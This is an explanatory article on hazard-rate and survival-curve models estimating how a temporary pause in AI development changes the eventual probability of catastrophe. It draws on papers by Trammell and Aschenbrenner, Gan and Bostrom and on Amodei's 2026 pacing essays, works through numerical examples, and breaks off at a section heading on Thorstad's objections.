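# How a temporary pause in AI development changes the eventual probability of catastrophe: hazard-rate and survival-curve models

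## Hazard rates, survival curves and the kinds of pause

Hazard-rate models treat an AI catastrophe as an event that could happen at any time, with a probability per month or per year that changes as the technology advances. Researchers use them to estimate how a temporary pause in AI development would change the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that actuaries use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures.

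Authors define the catastrophe differently. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper about dangerous technology in general, defines it as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which deals with AI specifically, defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The same mathematics works for both definitions because it requires only that the event be permanent and happen at most once.

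A pause is a temporary stop in the advance of frontier capability (the capability of the strongest existing AI systems). It can lower the probability of an eventual catastrophe, leave it unchanged, or raise it.

### The 2026 calls for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, since competitive pressure discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They named no length of delay, but wanted a slowdown to be possible in case people needed longer to deal with new dangers, improve security and set up better oversight.

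By September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signers, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). He thought the same idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

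The November sequel discusses shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slower pace instead. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable new model could not be used to improve later ones. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

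In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would, on generous assumptions, delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. The estimated delay from the six-week pretraining pause, with other research continuing, was two or three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. In the hazard models, the pause length δ counts only time in which capability stands still, so a six-week halt to one activity at one company may add almost nothing to δ. Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much delay would be enough, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

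### From hazard rate to survival probability

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If λ is 0.01 a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.99 for one month, 0.99 × 0.99 for two, and 0.886 for twelve.

The general rule comes from doing the same thing with ever shorter steps. Over a short step of length Δt the chance of survival is about 1 − λΔt, which is very nearly e^(−λΔt). Surviving the whole stretch means surviving every step, so the chances multiply, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. As the steps shrink, the exponents add up to the area under the graph of λ. That area is the cumulative hazard, H, and it fixes the survival probability, S:

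H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(τ) dτ

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

The probability that the catastrophe has happened by date t is 1 − S(t). As t goes to infinity, this approaches the eventual risk, P = 1 − e^(−H), where H now covers the whole future. The eventual risk can be far larger than the risk by a given date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that long-run survival is possible only if H is finite. Roughly, this means the world must at some point start growing ever safer.

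Gan converts between hazard rates and risk in both directions. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of surviving that year is e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, so the risk is roughly 11 percent. A risk P converts back to a cumulative hazard through H = −ln(1 − P). The AI Futures Project's scenario of full-speed development has a 75 percent risk, which means a one-quarter chance of survival and H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Spread evenly over the scenario's 18 months, this would be a hazard rate of about 0.077 a month.

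A hazard rate is measured per unit of time and is not a probability, so its numerical value depends on the unit. A rate of 0.01 a month is the same as 0.12 a year. The value can also exceed 1. At a constant rate of 2 per year, H after a year is 2 and the probability of catastrophe within that year is about 86 percent.

The risk over several periods can be found by adding their cumulative hazards, but not by adding their probabilities. Ten successive years with H = 0.12 each have a total hazard of 1.2, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 percent. Each year carries an 11.3 percent risk for anyone alive at its start, and adding those probabilities would give an impossible 113 percent, because it ignores that each later year's risk applies only if the earlier years passed safely. Similarly, two successive 50 percent risks each have a cumulative hazard of ln 2,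 so their total hazard is ln 4 and their combined risk is 75 percent. Hazard rates also add when two sources of catastrophe are present over the same months.

P rises and falls with H, so whether a pause raises or lowers P depends only on whether it adds or removes area under the hazard curve. The size of the change in P also depends on how much hazard there was to begin with. Removing 0.1 from a cumulative hazard of 0.1 reduces the risk from 9.5 percent to zero, but removing 0.1 from a cumulative hazard of 3 reduces it only from 95.0 percent to 94.5 percent.

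### State hazard and step hazard

Two dangers with the same hazard rate today can respond quite differently to delay. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates the longer we stay in a given condition. The standard example, also used in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid impact. If nobody builds a way to deflect asteroids, the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

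For AI, Gan says state hazard comes from a model already in use, which may act against its developers' intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard comes from training a more powerful successor, because the developers cannot be sure beforehand how it will behave. The size of this hazard depends on how much more capable the successor is.

Writing F for the capability level, the two kinds combine as

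λ = u(F) + v(F) × dF/dt

where u(F) is the state hazard per month at level F and v(F) the step hazard per unit of advance. Over any stretch of development the second term adds up to ∫ v(F) dF, and time has dropped out of it. The first term adds up to ∫ u(F) dt, which depends on how many months development spends at each level. Crossing the same range of capability twice as fast halves the state hazard from that range and leaves the step hazard alone.

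Suppose, for illustration, that a model in use carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the advance to its successor carries a total step hazard of 0.2. If the successor arrives after six months, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26. If it arrives after twelve, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. The slower pace adds state hazard without reducing step hazard. During a complete pause, dF/dt is zero, so step hazard is postponed until development resumes, while state hazard continues to accumulate.

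The assumption that step hazard doesn't depend on speed is contestable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, relax it by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of advance raised to a power ζ. With ζ = 1, the total hazard is the same at any speed, as above. With ζ > 1, running risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, and slower progress reduces the total even if nobody learns anything from the extra time. Someone who expects a rushed training run to be more dangerous than a careful one is assuming something like ζ > 1. The distinction between state and step hazards can also blur. If a new model's flaws show up only after months of use, the advance caused the danger, but the danger is spread over time, as with a state hazard.

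### A pause as an edit to the hazard curve

The hazard curve is the graph of λ against time for a given course of action. In the November essay, Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. The hazard models are compatible with this objection. They compare the curve under a pause with the curve on a reference path, which is the course that development and its hazards would take without the pause.

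Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a sudden jump forward in technology as cutting a slice out of the hazard curve. A pause instead inserts a slice, whose height is the hazard rate when development stops. The new curve follows the original until the pause, stays flat during it, and then follows the rest of the original, delayed by the length of the pause.

Before the pause, the curve is the same as on the reference path. (A pause with a known start date might change even this part, for instance by giving developers a reason to rush, but the simplest models leave that out.)

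With capability held still, the hazard rate during the pause is w, its value when the pause begins. If w stays constant, a pause of length δ adds wδ to the area under the hazard curve. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers from one in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. The first produces no new safety knowledge. The second adds to a stock of safety knowledge, Z, at a learning rate of m per unit of time, which gives Z = mδ by the end if m is constant. This stock multiplies later hazards by e^(−Z), so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to Z halves them. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, so any number for m is a judgment.

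After the pause comes the part of the curve that the reference path still had ahead of it. Call its area R, the remaining hazard, and let R′ be the corresponding area once the pause has done its work. The change in cumulative hazard is then

ΔH = wδ + R′ − R

A pause lowers the eventual risk if R′ is lower than R by more than wδ. It can change the later curve in five ways.

| Change to the later curve | Example of a cause | Effect on the remaining hazard |
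|---|---|---|
| Moved | Development resumes at its old speed with nothing learned | R′ = R |
| Lowered | Safety research during the pause | R′ = e^(−Z) × R, if the knowledge protects all later models equally |
| Raised | A less careful developer takes the lead during the pause | R′ is larger than R |
| Compressed in time | Developers advance faster afterwards, using computing power that piled up during the pause | The state part shrinks and the step part stays the same |
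| Extended | Development resumes at a slower speed than before | The state part grows and the step part stays the same |

The last two rows assume ζ = 1 and hold the danger at each capability level fixed. Compression can look like added total risk on a graph, because fitting the same step hazard into fewer months makes the curve taller and each of those months more dangerous, but the area under the curve stays the same. Rushing may also make each step more dangerous, which would raise the compressed curve further and increase the area.

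In the extreme case of extension, capability would stand still forever at a level with any positive state hazard. The area under the hazard curve would then grow without limit, and a catastrophe would eventually become certain, which is how Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat permanent stagnation. The kind of slowdown Amodei wants is a milder extension, since it stretches development over more months without stopping it. Amodei's argument for it depends on alignment work in the added time also lowering the hazard curve.

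One pause can make several of these changes at once. Research might lower the later curve while accumulated computing power ("compute overhang") compresses it and a rival's progress raises it. The sign of ΔH then depends on the sizes of these effects.

### Symbols

The source papers use the same letters for different things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write δ for the hazard rate, X for cumulative hazard over all time, A for the level of technology and S for the survival probability. Gan writes A(t) for the remaining hazard and S for safety knowledge. From here on, each letter has one meaning across all the papers.

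| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Hazard rate: chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet |
| H | Cumulative hazard: the area under the hazard curve |
| S | Survival probability: e^(−H) |
| P | Eventual risk: the probability that a catastrophe ever happens |
| F | Capability level of the strongest AI, or the technology level in Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| δ | Length of the pause |
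| w | Pause hazard: the hazard rate when the pause begins, with capability held still |
| R | Remaining hazard: cumulative hazard still ahead on the reference path when the pause begins |
| Z | Safety knowledge: scales later hazards by e^(−Z) |
| m | Learning rate: safety knowledge gained per unit of time during the pause |
| b | Background hazard: catastrophic danger from sources other than advanced AI, such as nuclear war |

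## Why the danger after a pause decides the eventual risk

To survive for good, the world has to get through the time before the pause, the pause itself and everything that comes afterwards. Write H₀ for the cumulative hazard before the pause. The chance of getting through all of it is a product:

S = e^(−H₀) × e^(−wδ) × e^(−R′)

The reference path has the same first factor, no second factor, and e^(−R) in place of the third. A pause therefore multiplies the chance of eventual survival by e^(R − R′ − wδ). H₀ cancels, so the danger before the pause doesn't affect whether a pause helps. It does affect how much a pause changes the chance of eventual survival, measured from the beginning. If the world had only an even chance of reaching the pause, the gain or loss is half what it would be if reaching the pause were certain.

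In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) applies the same kind of product to the launch of a single superintelligent system, multiplying the chance that humanity survives until the launch by the chance that it survives the launch.

The third factor usually matters most. During a pause of months or years, the world is exposed to systems that already exist, whereas R includes the danger from every more capable system still to come.

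### A pause that only moves the danger

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the hazard rate without a pause is 0.05 a year for ten years and then zero, perhaps because researchers have by then worked out how to make advanced AI safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, so the eventual risk is 39.3 percent.

Suppose a five-year pause begins immediately, with a hazard rate of 0.01 a year while it lasts. This is lower than 0.05 because only state hazard remains during a pause. If the pause changes nothing else, the ten dangerous years run from year five to year fifteen. They still contribute 0.5, and the pause adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The cumulative hazard is then 0.55, and the eventual risk rises to 42.3 percent.

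A pure shift can't lower the eventual risk. Gan proves that a pause during which nobody learns anything adds exactly wδ to the cumulative hazard, provided that development afterwards follows the path it would otherwise have taken. Since wδ can't be negative, the eventual risk rises unless w = 0, meaning that waiting is perfectly safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that a growing literature on technology and existential risk assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe, although at least some risky technologies may already exist.

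So a pause has to lower the eventual risk through R′. If research during the five-year pause cuts the later hazard by 30 percent, the ten dangerous years add 0.35 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.5. The total is then 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, which gives an eventual risk of 33.0 percent.

A pure shift is a limiting case, because it assumes that the later hazard depends only on the level of capability and not on the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by an index of safety measures, and the index falls steadily over time whatever happens to technology. If technology pauses, the index keeps falling, so the later hazard is lower even though the pause prompted no extra research. In the ten-year illustration, improvements that would happen anyway would cancel the hazard of waiting if they cut the danger at each capability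 level by about 2.1 percent a year, since the world would reach each level after five more years of improvement.

### Risk by a date and eventual risk

The pure shift raises the eventual risk, but for almost fourteen years it appears to lower it. By year five, the probability that a catastrophe has happened is 22.1 percent without the pause and 4.9 percent with it. By year ten, the probabilities are 39.3 percent and 25.9 percent. They are equal at year fourteen, and by year fifteen the probability with the pause has reached its final value of 42.3 percent.

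A forecast for year ten overstates the benefit of the pause because half of the original danger, 0.25 out of 0.5, now falls after year ten. Leaving out this postponed danger makes it look as if the pause had prevented it.

Many published estimates of AI risk only cover the period up to a fixed date. Gan cites a forecast by the group Samotsvety Forecasting of a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) relies on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 percent for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the 21st century. A pause would lower either number if it moved some of the danger into the 22nd century, even if it made nothing safer. If nearly all the danger lies in the next thirty years, a five-year pause leaves nearly all of it before 2100, and the by-2100 risk is a good stand-in for the eventual risk. It's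 a poor stand-in if much of the danger lies in the 2090s, because the same pause would push some of that danger past 2100.

Estimates tied to an event avoid the problem. The same 2022 essay reports a survey in which experts gave, on average, an 18 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. Delaying its arrival does not by itself change that probability. The 75 percent in Gan's scenario is also tied to events, since it covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A pause lengthens this period, so the estimate still includes the postponed danger, but danger after the period ends counts only if the model adds it separately.

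### What a later catastrophe is worth to people alive now

The risk of catastrophe by a given date can still matter for its own sake, because people live through the years before a catastrophe. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what would happen if all progress moved forward by a year. If progress eventually causes humanity's end, that end also comes a year earlier, and the future is the same as before with one year missing. A year's delay would instead add a year at the current quality of life. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the end date, a delay still adds that year but removes one from the end, when life might have been much better.

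An AI catastrophe is an end of the first kind, but it may never happen, in which case a delay postpones whatever good AI would have done. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates how much this could matter to people already alive. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

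Suppose that the catastrophe in the ten-year illustration would kill everyone, and that any medical breakthrough would arrive when the dangerous years end. Bostrom's two death rates then give these averages for people alive at the start:

| Path | Eventual risk | Remaining years of life with no breakthrough | Remaining years of life with the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 39.3 percent | 25.9 | 668 |
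| Five-year pause, danger only moved | 42.3 percent | 26.4 | 566 |
| Five-year pause, later hazard cut by 30 percent | 33.0 percent | 29.3 | 656 |

Without a breakthrough, only postponing the danger adds about five months to the average life, even though the eventual risk is higher. The extra risk falls in later years, when many of these people would have already died of other causes.

With the breakthrough, the same pause shortens expected lifespan by about a hundred years. Roughly 12 percent of people die of ordinary causes during the five extra years of waiting and lose the chance of a very long life. Even the pause that cuts the later hazard by 30 percent gives a slightly shorter expected lifespan than no pause, though it lowers the eventual risk by more than six percentage points.

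These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure and on counting a year in the distant future as much as a year now. They also leave out everyone not yet born. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would look only at the column for eventual risk and prefer the third path.

### The break-even cut

Suppose the pause reduces the remaining hazard by a fraction c, so that R′ = (1 − c)R. The eventual risk falls if the saving, cR, is larger than the exposure during the pause, wδ. The break-even cut is therefore

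c* = wδ / R

In the illustration, the required cut is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 percent. The assumed cut is 30 percent, three times as large, so the eventual risk fell.

The danger after a pause largely determines the eventual risk only when wδ is small compared with R. The table changes one feature of the illustration at a time. Its last column shows the eventual risk if the later hazard falls by 30 percent in every case. Without a pause, the risk would be 39.3 percent.

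| Pause | Exposure, wδ | Remaining hazard, R | Break-even cut | Eventual risk with a 30 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, at the start, hazard 0.01 a year | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 percent | 33.0 percent |
| Twenty-five years instead of five | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50 percent | 45.1 percent |
| Hazard of 0.04 a year instead of 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40 percent | 42.3 percent |
| Start after eight years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50 percent | 40.5 percent |
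| Start after nine years | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 percent | 41.4 percent |

A 30 percent improvement in later safety is more than enough in the first row but too little in the others. A long pause means more time exposed to risk. When the hazard during a pause is high, much of the danger comes from models already in use, which halting new development does not remove. A pause that starts late can reduce risk only in what remains of the dangerous period.

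Past a certain point no improvement is large enough. At 0.01 a year, a pause longer than fifty years adds more hazard than the entire 0.5 that lay ahead, so it would raise the eventual risk even if it made all later AI perfectly safe. (A fifty-year pause might of course produce far more safety than a five-year one, so a fixed 30 percent is unfair to long pauses. But the limit holds however much researchers learn, if the hazard of waiting stays where it was.)

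Gan's scenario gives some idea of what the ratio might be for AI. Its numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project and from Gan's own modelling choices. At the start of the period, w is 0.00235 a month and R is 1.386. A twelve-month pause in which nothing was learned and computing power stayed fixed would add 0.028, raising the eventual risk from 75 percent to about 75.7 percent. The break-even cut is only about 2 percent.

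With continued safety research, the twelve-month pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.028, because the research also makes the existing model safer during the pause. The cumulative hazard after the pause drops about 64 percent, from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk of catastrophe.

The 64 percent is derived from an assumed risk of 40 percent, so it is not a finding about what a year of safety research can do. Gan took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project, which had given it as the likely risk under a different policy, a government cap on each company's risk with outside assessors. Gan then solved for the research productivity that would produce the same risk after a twelve-month pause. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calls the 40 percent an imposed target and its use for this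 kind of pause a modelling assumption.

The 2 percent break-even cut is more informative because it doesn't depend on how productive research is. It does depend on Gan's assumptions that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range and that existing models account for half of the hazard at any moment. The model in use at the start of the period is an AI that fully automates software engineering. If it were ten times as dangerous as Gan assumes, and the danger ahead were the same, the break-even cut would be about 20 percent.

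*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes a guess that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point. If that guess is right, a year's delay lowers the total risk only if other dangers add less than about one percentage point during that year.

### Danger that never ends

So far R has been finite. In the illustration, the danger stops after ten years. Suppose instead that the hazard rate falls to 0.001 a year after those ten years and stays there. The probability of catastrophe is then 44.6 percent by year 100, 77.5 percent by year 1,000 and 99.6 percent by year 5,000. As with permanent stagnation, any constant floor above zero makes a catastrophe certain in the end.

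If the yearly hazard never falls below some floor above zero, the total hazard over all time is infinite, and a pause can't make eventual catastrophe less likely. A pause that only shifts the hazard curve adds a finite amount to that infinite total. If research during the pause lowers the floor by 30 percent, the floor is still above zero and the total is still infinite. The pause can still change when a catastrophe happens. Cutting the floor from 0.001 a year to 0.0007 lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe, once the floor is reached, from 1,000 years to about 1,430. That is a large benefit, but it doesn't change the eventual risk, P, which is 100 percent either way.

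The eventual risk changes only if something removes the floor on the background risk of extinction or makes that floor keep falling. Binder concludes that if the background risk never drops below some positive constant and a superintelligent system could end that risk, humanity should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is, because any chance of survival is better than none.

Strictly speaking, the hazard rate never falls to zero, because natural existential catastrophes remain possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that such catastrophes have a hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year. They count only catastrophes that humans cause, and the eventual risk in this kind of model has to be read as excluding natural ones too.

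A hazard rate can fall towards zero too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. Suppose the rate is 0.05/(1 + t) a year, where t is the number of years from now. It starts at 0.05 and is below 0.0005 after a century. The cumulative hazard by year t is 0.05 × ln(1 + t), which grows without limit, although each tenfold increase in time adds only about 0.115. The world has a 79 percent chance of surviving the first century, a 50 percent chance of surviving a million years, and a zero percent chance of surviving forever.

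If the hazard rate falls slightly faster, as 0.05/(1 + t)^1.1, its total over all time is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the eventual risk is 39.3 percent, the same as in the ten-year illustration without a pause. In general, a hazard rate that falls like 1/t^p has a finite total if p is greater than 1 and an infinite one otherwise.

The two curves are hard to tell apart for a long time. The risk over the first hundred years is 20.6 percent with a power of 1 and 16.9 percent with a power of 1.1. Nobody could forecast the hazard rate well enough to know which curve the world will follow, even though catastrophe is eventually certain under the first and permanent survival is more likely than not under the second.

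Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a calendar-driven safety index has the same threshold. The technology level grows as (1 + t)^k and the safety index falls as (1 + t)^(−2), so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). The total hazard over all time is finite if k is less than 1. It is 2 when k = 0.5, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival, and infinite when k = 1.5.

A temporary pause in technology delays growth by a few years but leaves k unchanged, so it can't make an infinite total finite. A lasting change of speed can, and in this example it would have to be a slowdown, because safety improves independently of technology, which must not outpace it. In the paper's main model, where the hazard depends only on the technology level, a permanent acceleration can instead make survival possible by moving the world through the dangerous levels fast enough.

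Gan also tries a version in which danger continues after the most capable AI arrives. Ongoing safety research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard each month, so the hazard rate falls exponentially. An exponential decline is faster than any power of t, so the total hazard is finite. If the rate were 0.01 a month when this period began, the total from then on would be only about 0.12.

Gan's estimate for a year-long pause devoted to safety research changes little if the danger continues after the most capable AI arrives. With the risk at full speed set to 75 percent in both cases, the pause lowers the risk by 54.8 percentage points if the danger ends at that point and by 55.5 points if it continues. The second figure assumes that research never stops reducing the danger. If the hazard rate instead levelled off above zero, the eventual risk would be 100 percent with or without the pause.

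## When a pause prolongs exposure to existing dangers

In the main model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. There is no step hazard, and time alone doesn't make anything safer, so waiting can only prolong existing dangers. The model therefore isolates the term wδ, the hazard that builds up while development stands still.

In this model, the technology level F covers everything people know how to do at a given point, whether dangerous, such as engineering pathogens, or protective, such as developing vaccines against them. The hazard rate λ(F) reflects the combined effect of this knowledge on risk, so it can rise or fall as F increases. The model requires only that λ(F) is always above zero and that technology keeps advancing without limit.

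### Adding up the hazard by technology level

Halving the speed of progress over a range of levels doubles the state hazard from that range, as explained earlier. The same reasoning gives the total for any path of technology if we divide the whole future into thin bands of technology instead of short periods of time. Technology advances at a speed of dF/dt, so it crosses a band of width dF in a time of dF divided by dF/dt. Multiplying that time by the hazard rate gives the band's contribution, and adding up all the bands gives the same area as before:

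H = ∫ λ(F(t)) dt = ∫ λ(F) × 1/(dF/dt) dF

The first integral runs over time, from now to the end of time, and the second runs over technology levels, from today's level upwards. The speed of progress appears only in the denominator of the second integral. The world has to cross every level eventually, and speed can change only how long it spends at each one.

A slowdown over any range of levels therefore raises the hazard accumulated in that range. If the total hazard was finite, it is now larger and the chance of survival is lower. A complete pause would mean dividing by zero, but we can treat it as the limit of a slowdown in which technology takes δ extra years to cross a very thin band of levels. The hazard rate hardly changes within the band, so the extra years add λ(F) × δ to the total, which is wδ again.

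Even if a very dangerous period lies ahead, the world crosses the peak in the hazard either way, so in this model a pause beforehand only adds to the total. In the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suspected instead that the case for speeding through fails if the peak is high enough. But a high peak makes R large compared with wδ, so a much smaller improvement in later safety would justify the pause. Someone who wants to stop before a dangerous peak is probably expecting such an improvement, which this model leaves out.

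A temporary slowdown makes no difference if the total hazard is already infinite, while permanent stagnation makes even a finite total infinite. Retreating to a safer state doesn't help either, unless the world can stay there without any danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century again, including its nuclear standoffs. With enough repeats, a catastrophe would presumably happen in one of them.

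### Why richer societies might become safer

So far, the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate ever to fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of survival is, in the paper's words, acting "on the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses".

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examines the same hope as the time of perils hypothesis, the view that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. People who think current risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to imply that risk will keep rising. The dangerous period would also have to be short. At a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving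 two centuries, but only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with an economic argument. In their second model, F is also the most that society could consume. It actually consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but dangerous production method. Consumption is C = xF, and the hazard rate is

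λ = k × F^α × x^β

where k is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the technology level then doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and society keeps its old level of consumption, x halves and the hazard rate falls to 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. So growth gives society the means to become safer without becoming poorer. This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise the hazard never falls unless consumption shrinks towards zero.

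Whether society uses those means depends on how much it values extra consumption. The model measures this with γ, the curvature of the utility function. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), so with γ = 1.5, doubling consumption makes the next unit worth about 65 percent less. A planner, who may care little about the distant future, chooses x by weighing consumption now against the value of the future, v. Once it is worth giving anything up, the best choice satisfies

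C^(1−γ) = β × λ × v

The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage. The right side is the expected loss from the added risk, since each extra percent of consumption raises the hazard rate by β percent and a catastrophe would destroy v.

In a poor society the benefit is larger even at x = 1, so the society gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so x starts to fall, which eventually lowers the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution and income.

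Rearranging the condition gives λ = C^(1−γ) / (βv), and whether the hazard rate falls fast enough for survival depends on γ:

- If γ is greater than 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so v levels off. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, and survival is possible.
- If γ is exactly 1, v keeps growing in proportion to time. The hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is too slow.
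- If γ is less than 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero.

The central value of 1.5 comes from macroeconomic studies of saving, asset prices and labour supply. Those studies concern ordinary economic choices, so the number may not apply to how a society would trade consumption against its own extinction.

A society that expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect, so it takes more care now. If people instead expect a pause to hold technology still for a while, the value of the future, v, is lower, and a planner who has already begun making sacrifices for safety makes slightly smaller ones during the pause.

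### A ten-year standstill in the simulation

In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model with technology growing at 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent. The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. They set the current hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The hazard rate rises to about 0.18 percent around year 100 and then declines, in the long run by only 0.4 percent of its value each year. The chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65 percent.

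In the model, a ten-year jump in technology removes the next ten years of hazard, an area of about 0.011 under the hazard curve, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

They don't work out the opposite case, but it follows from the same numbers. A ten-year standstill at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. That multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−0.01), lowering it from 65 percent to about 64.4 percent. The loss is slightly smaller than the gain from the leap because the leap skips years in which the hazard rate would have been rising. The calculation doesn't need to account for a change in policy, since the planner in the simulation is not yet giving up any consumption for safety.

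Only the first two rows of this table come from the paper. The others are calculations from its parameters.

| Change to the technology path | Change in cumulative hazard | Chance of survival from now on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65 percent |
| Ten-year leap forward now | −0.011 | 65.7 percent |
| Ten-year standstill now | +0.010 | 64.4 percent |
| Ten-year standstill at the peak | +0.018 | 63.9 percent |
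| Return to the technology of 1949 | +0.042 | 62.3 percent |
| Hundred-year standstill now | +0.100 | 58.8 percent |
| Permanent standstill now | Infinite | Zero |

Web Smith, in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes from the paper that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true of the last row, but a ten-year freeze raises the probability of catastrophe by about two thirds of a percentage point.

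A small cut in the later hazard would also offset the added risk. A 65 percent chance of survival implies a remaining hazard, R, of about 0.43, so a ten-year standstill breaks even if it reduces R by 0.01 / 0.43, or 2.3 percent. In Gan's scenario, the break-even reduction was about the same for a pause of only twelve months, because both the current and the later hazard are much higher there.

The standstill delays every level of technology by ten years, which leaves the hazard rate at any given date long after the peak about 4 percent higher. In the model, making the planner slightly more patient, by lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, would also be enough to cancel that increase. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a proportional change in technology eventually matters more than an equal one in the discount rate only if γ is high. With the simulation's α and β, γ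 would have to be above 3.

A lasting slowdown, however, can make catastrophe certain even if growth never stops. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the chance of survival with the simulation's parameters would be zero unless that power was greater than 5. With a power of 5 or less, society would still get richer and safer, but too slowly for the total hazard to stay finite.

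The preference for speed also depends on γ being above 1. If it is below 1, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster growth can bring it closer. With γ = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the hazard rate would settle at 0.5 percent a year, an average wait of 200 years. A world that stopped for good at 0.1 percent a year would last 1,000 years on average.

### Thorstad's objections and the policy assumption

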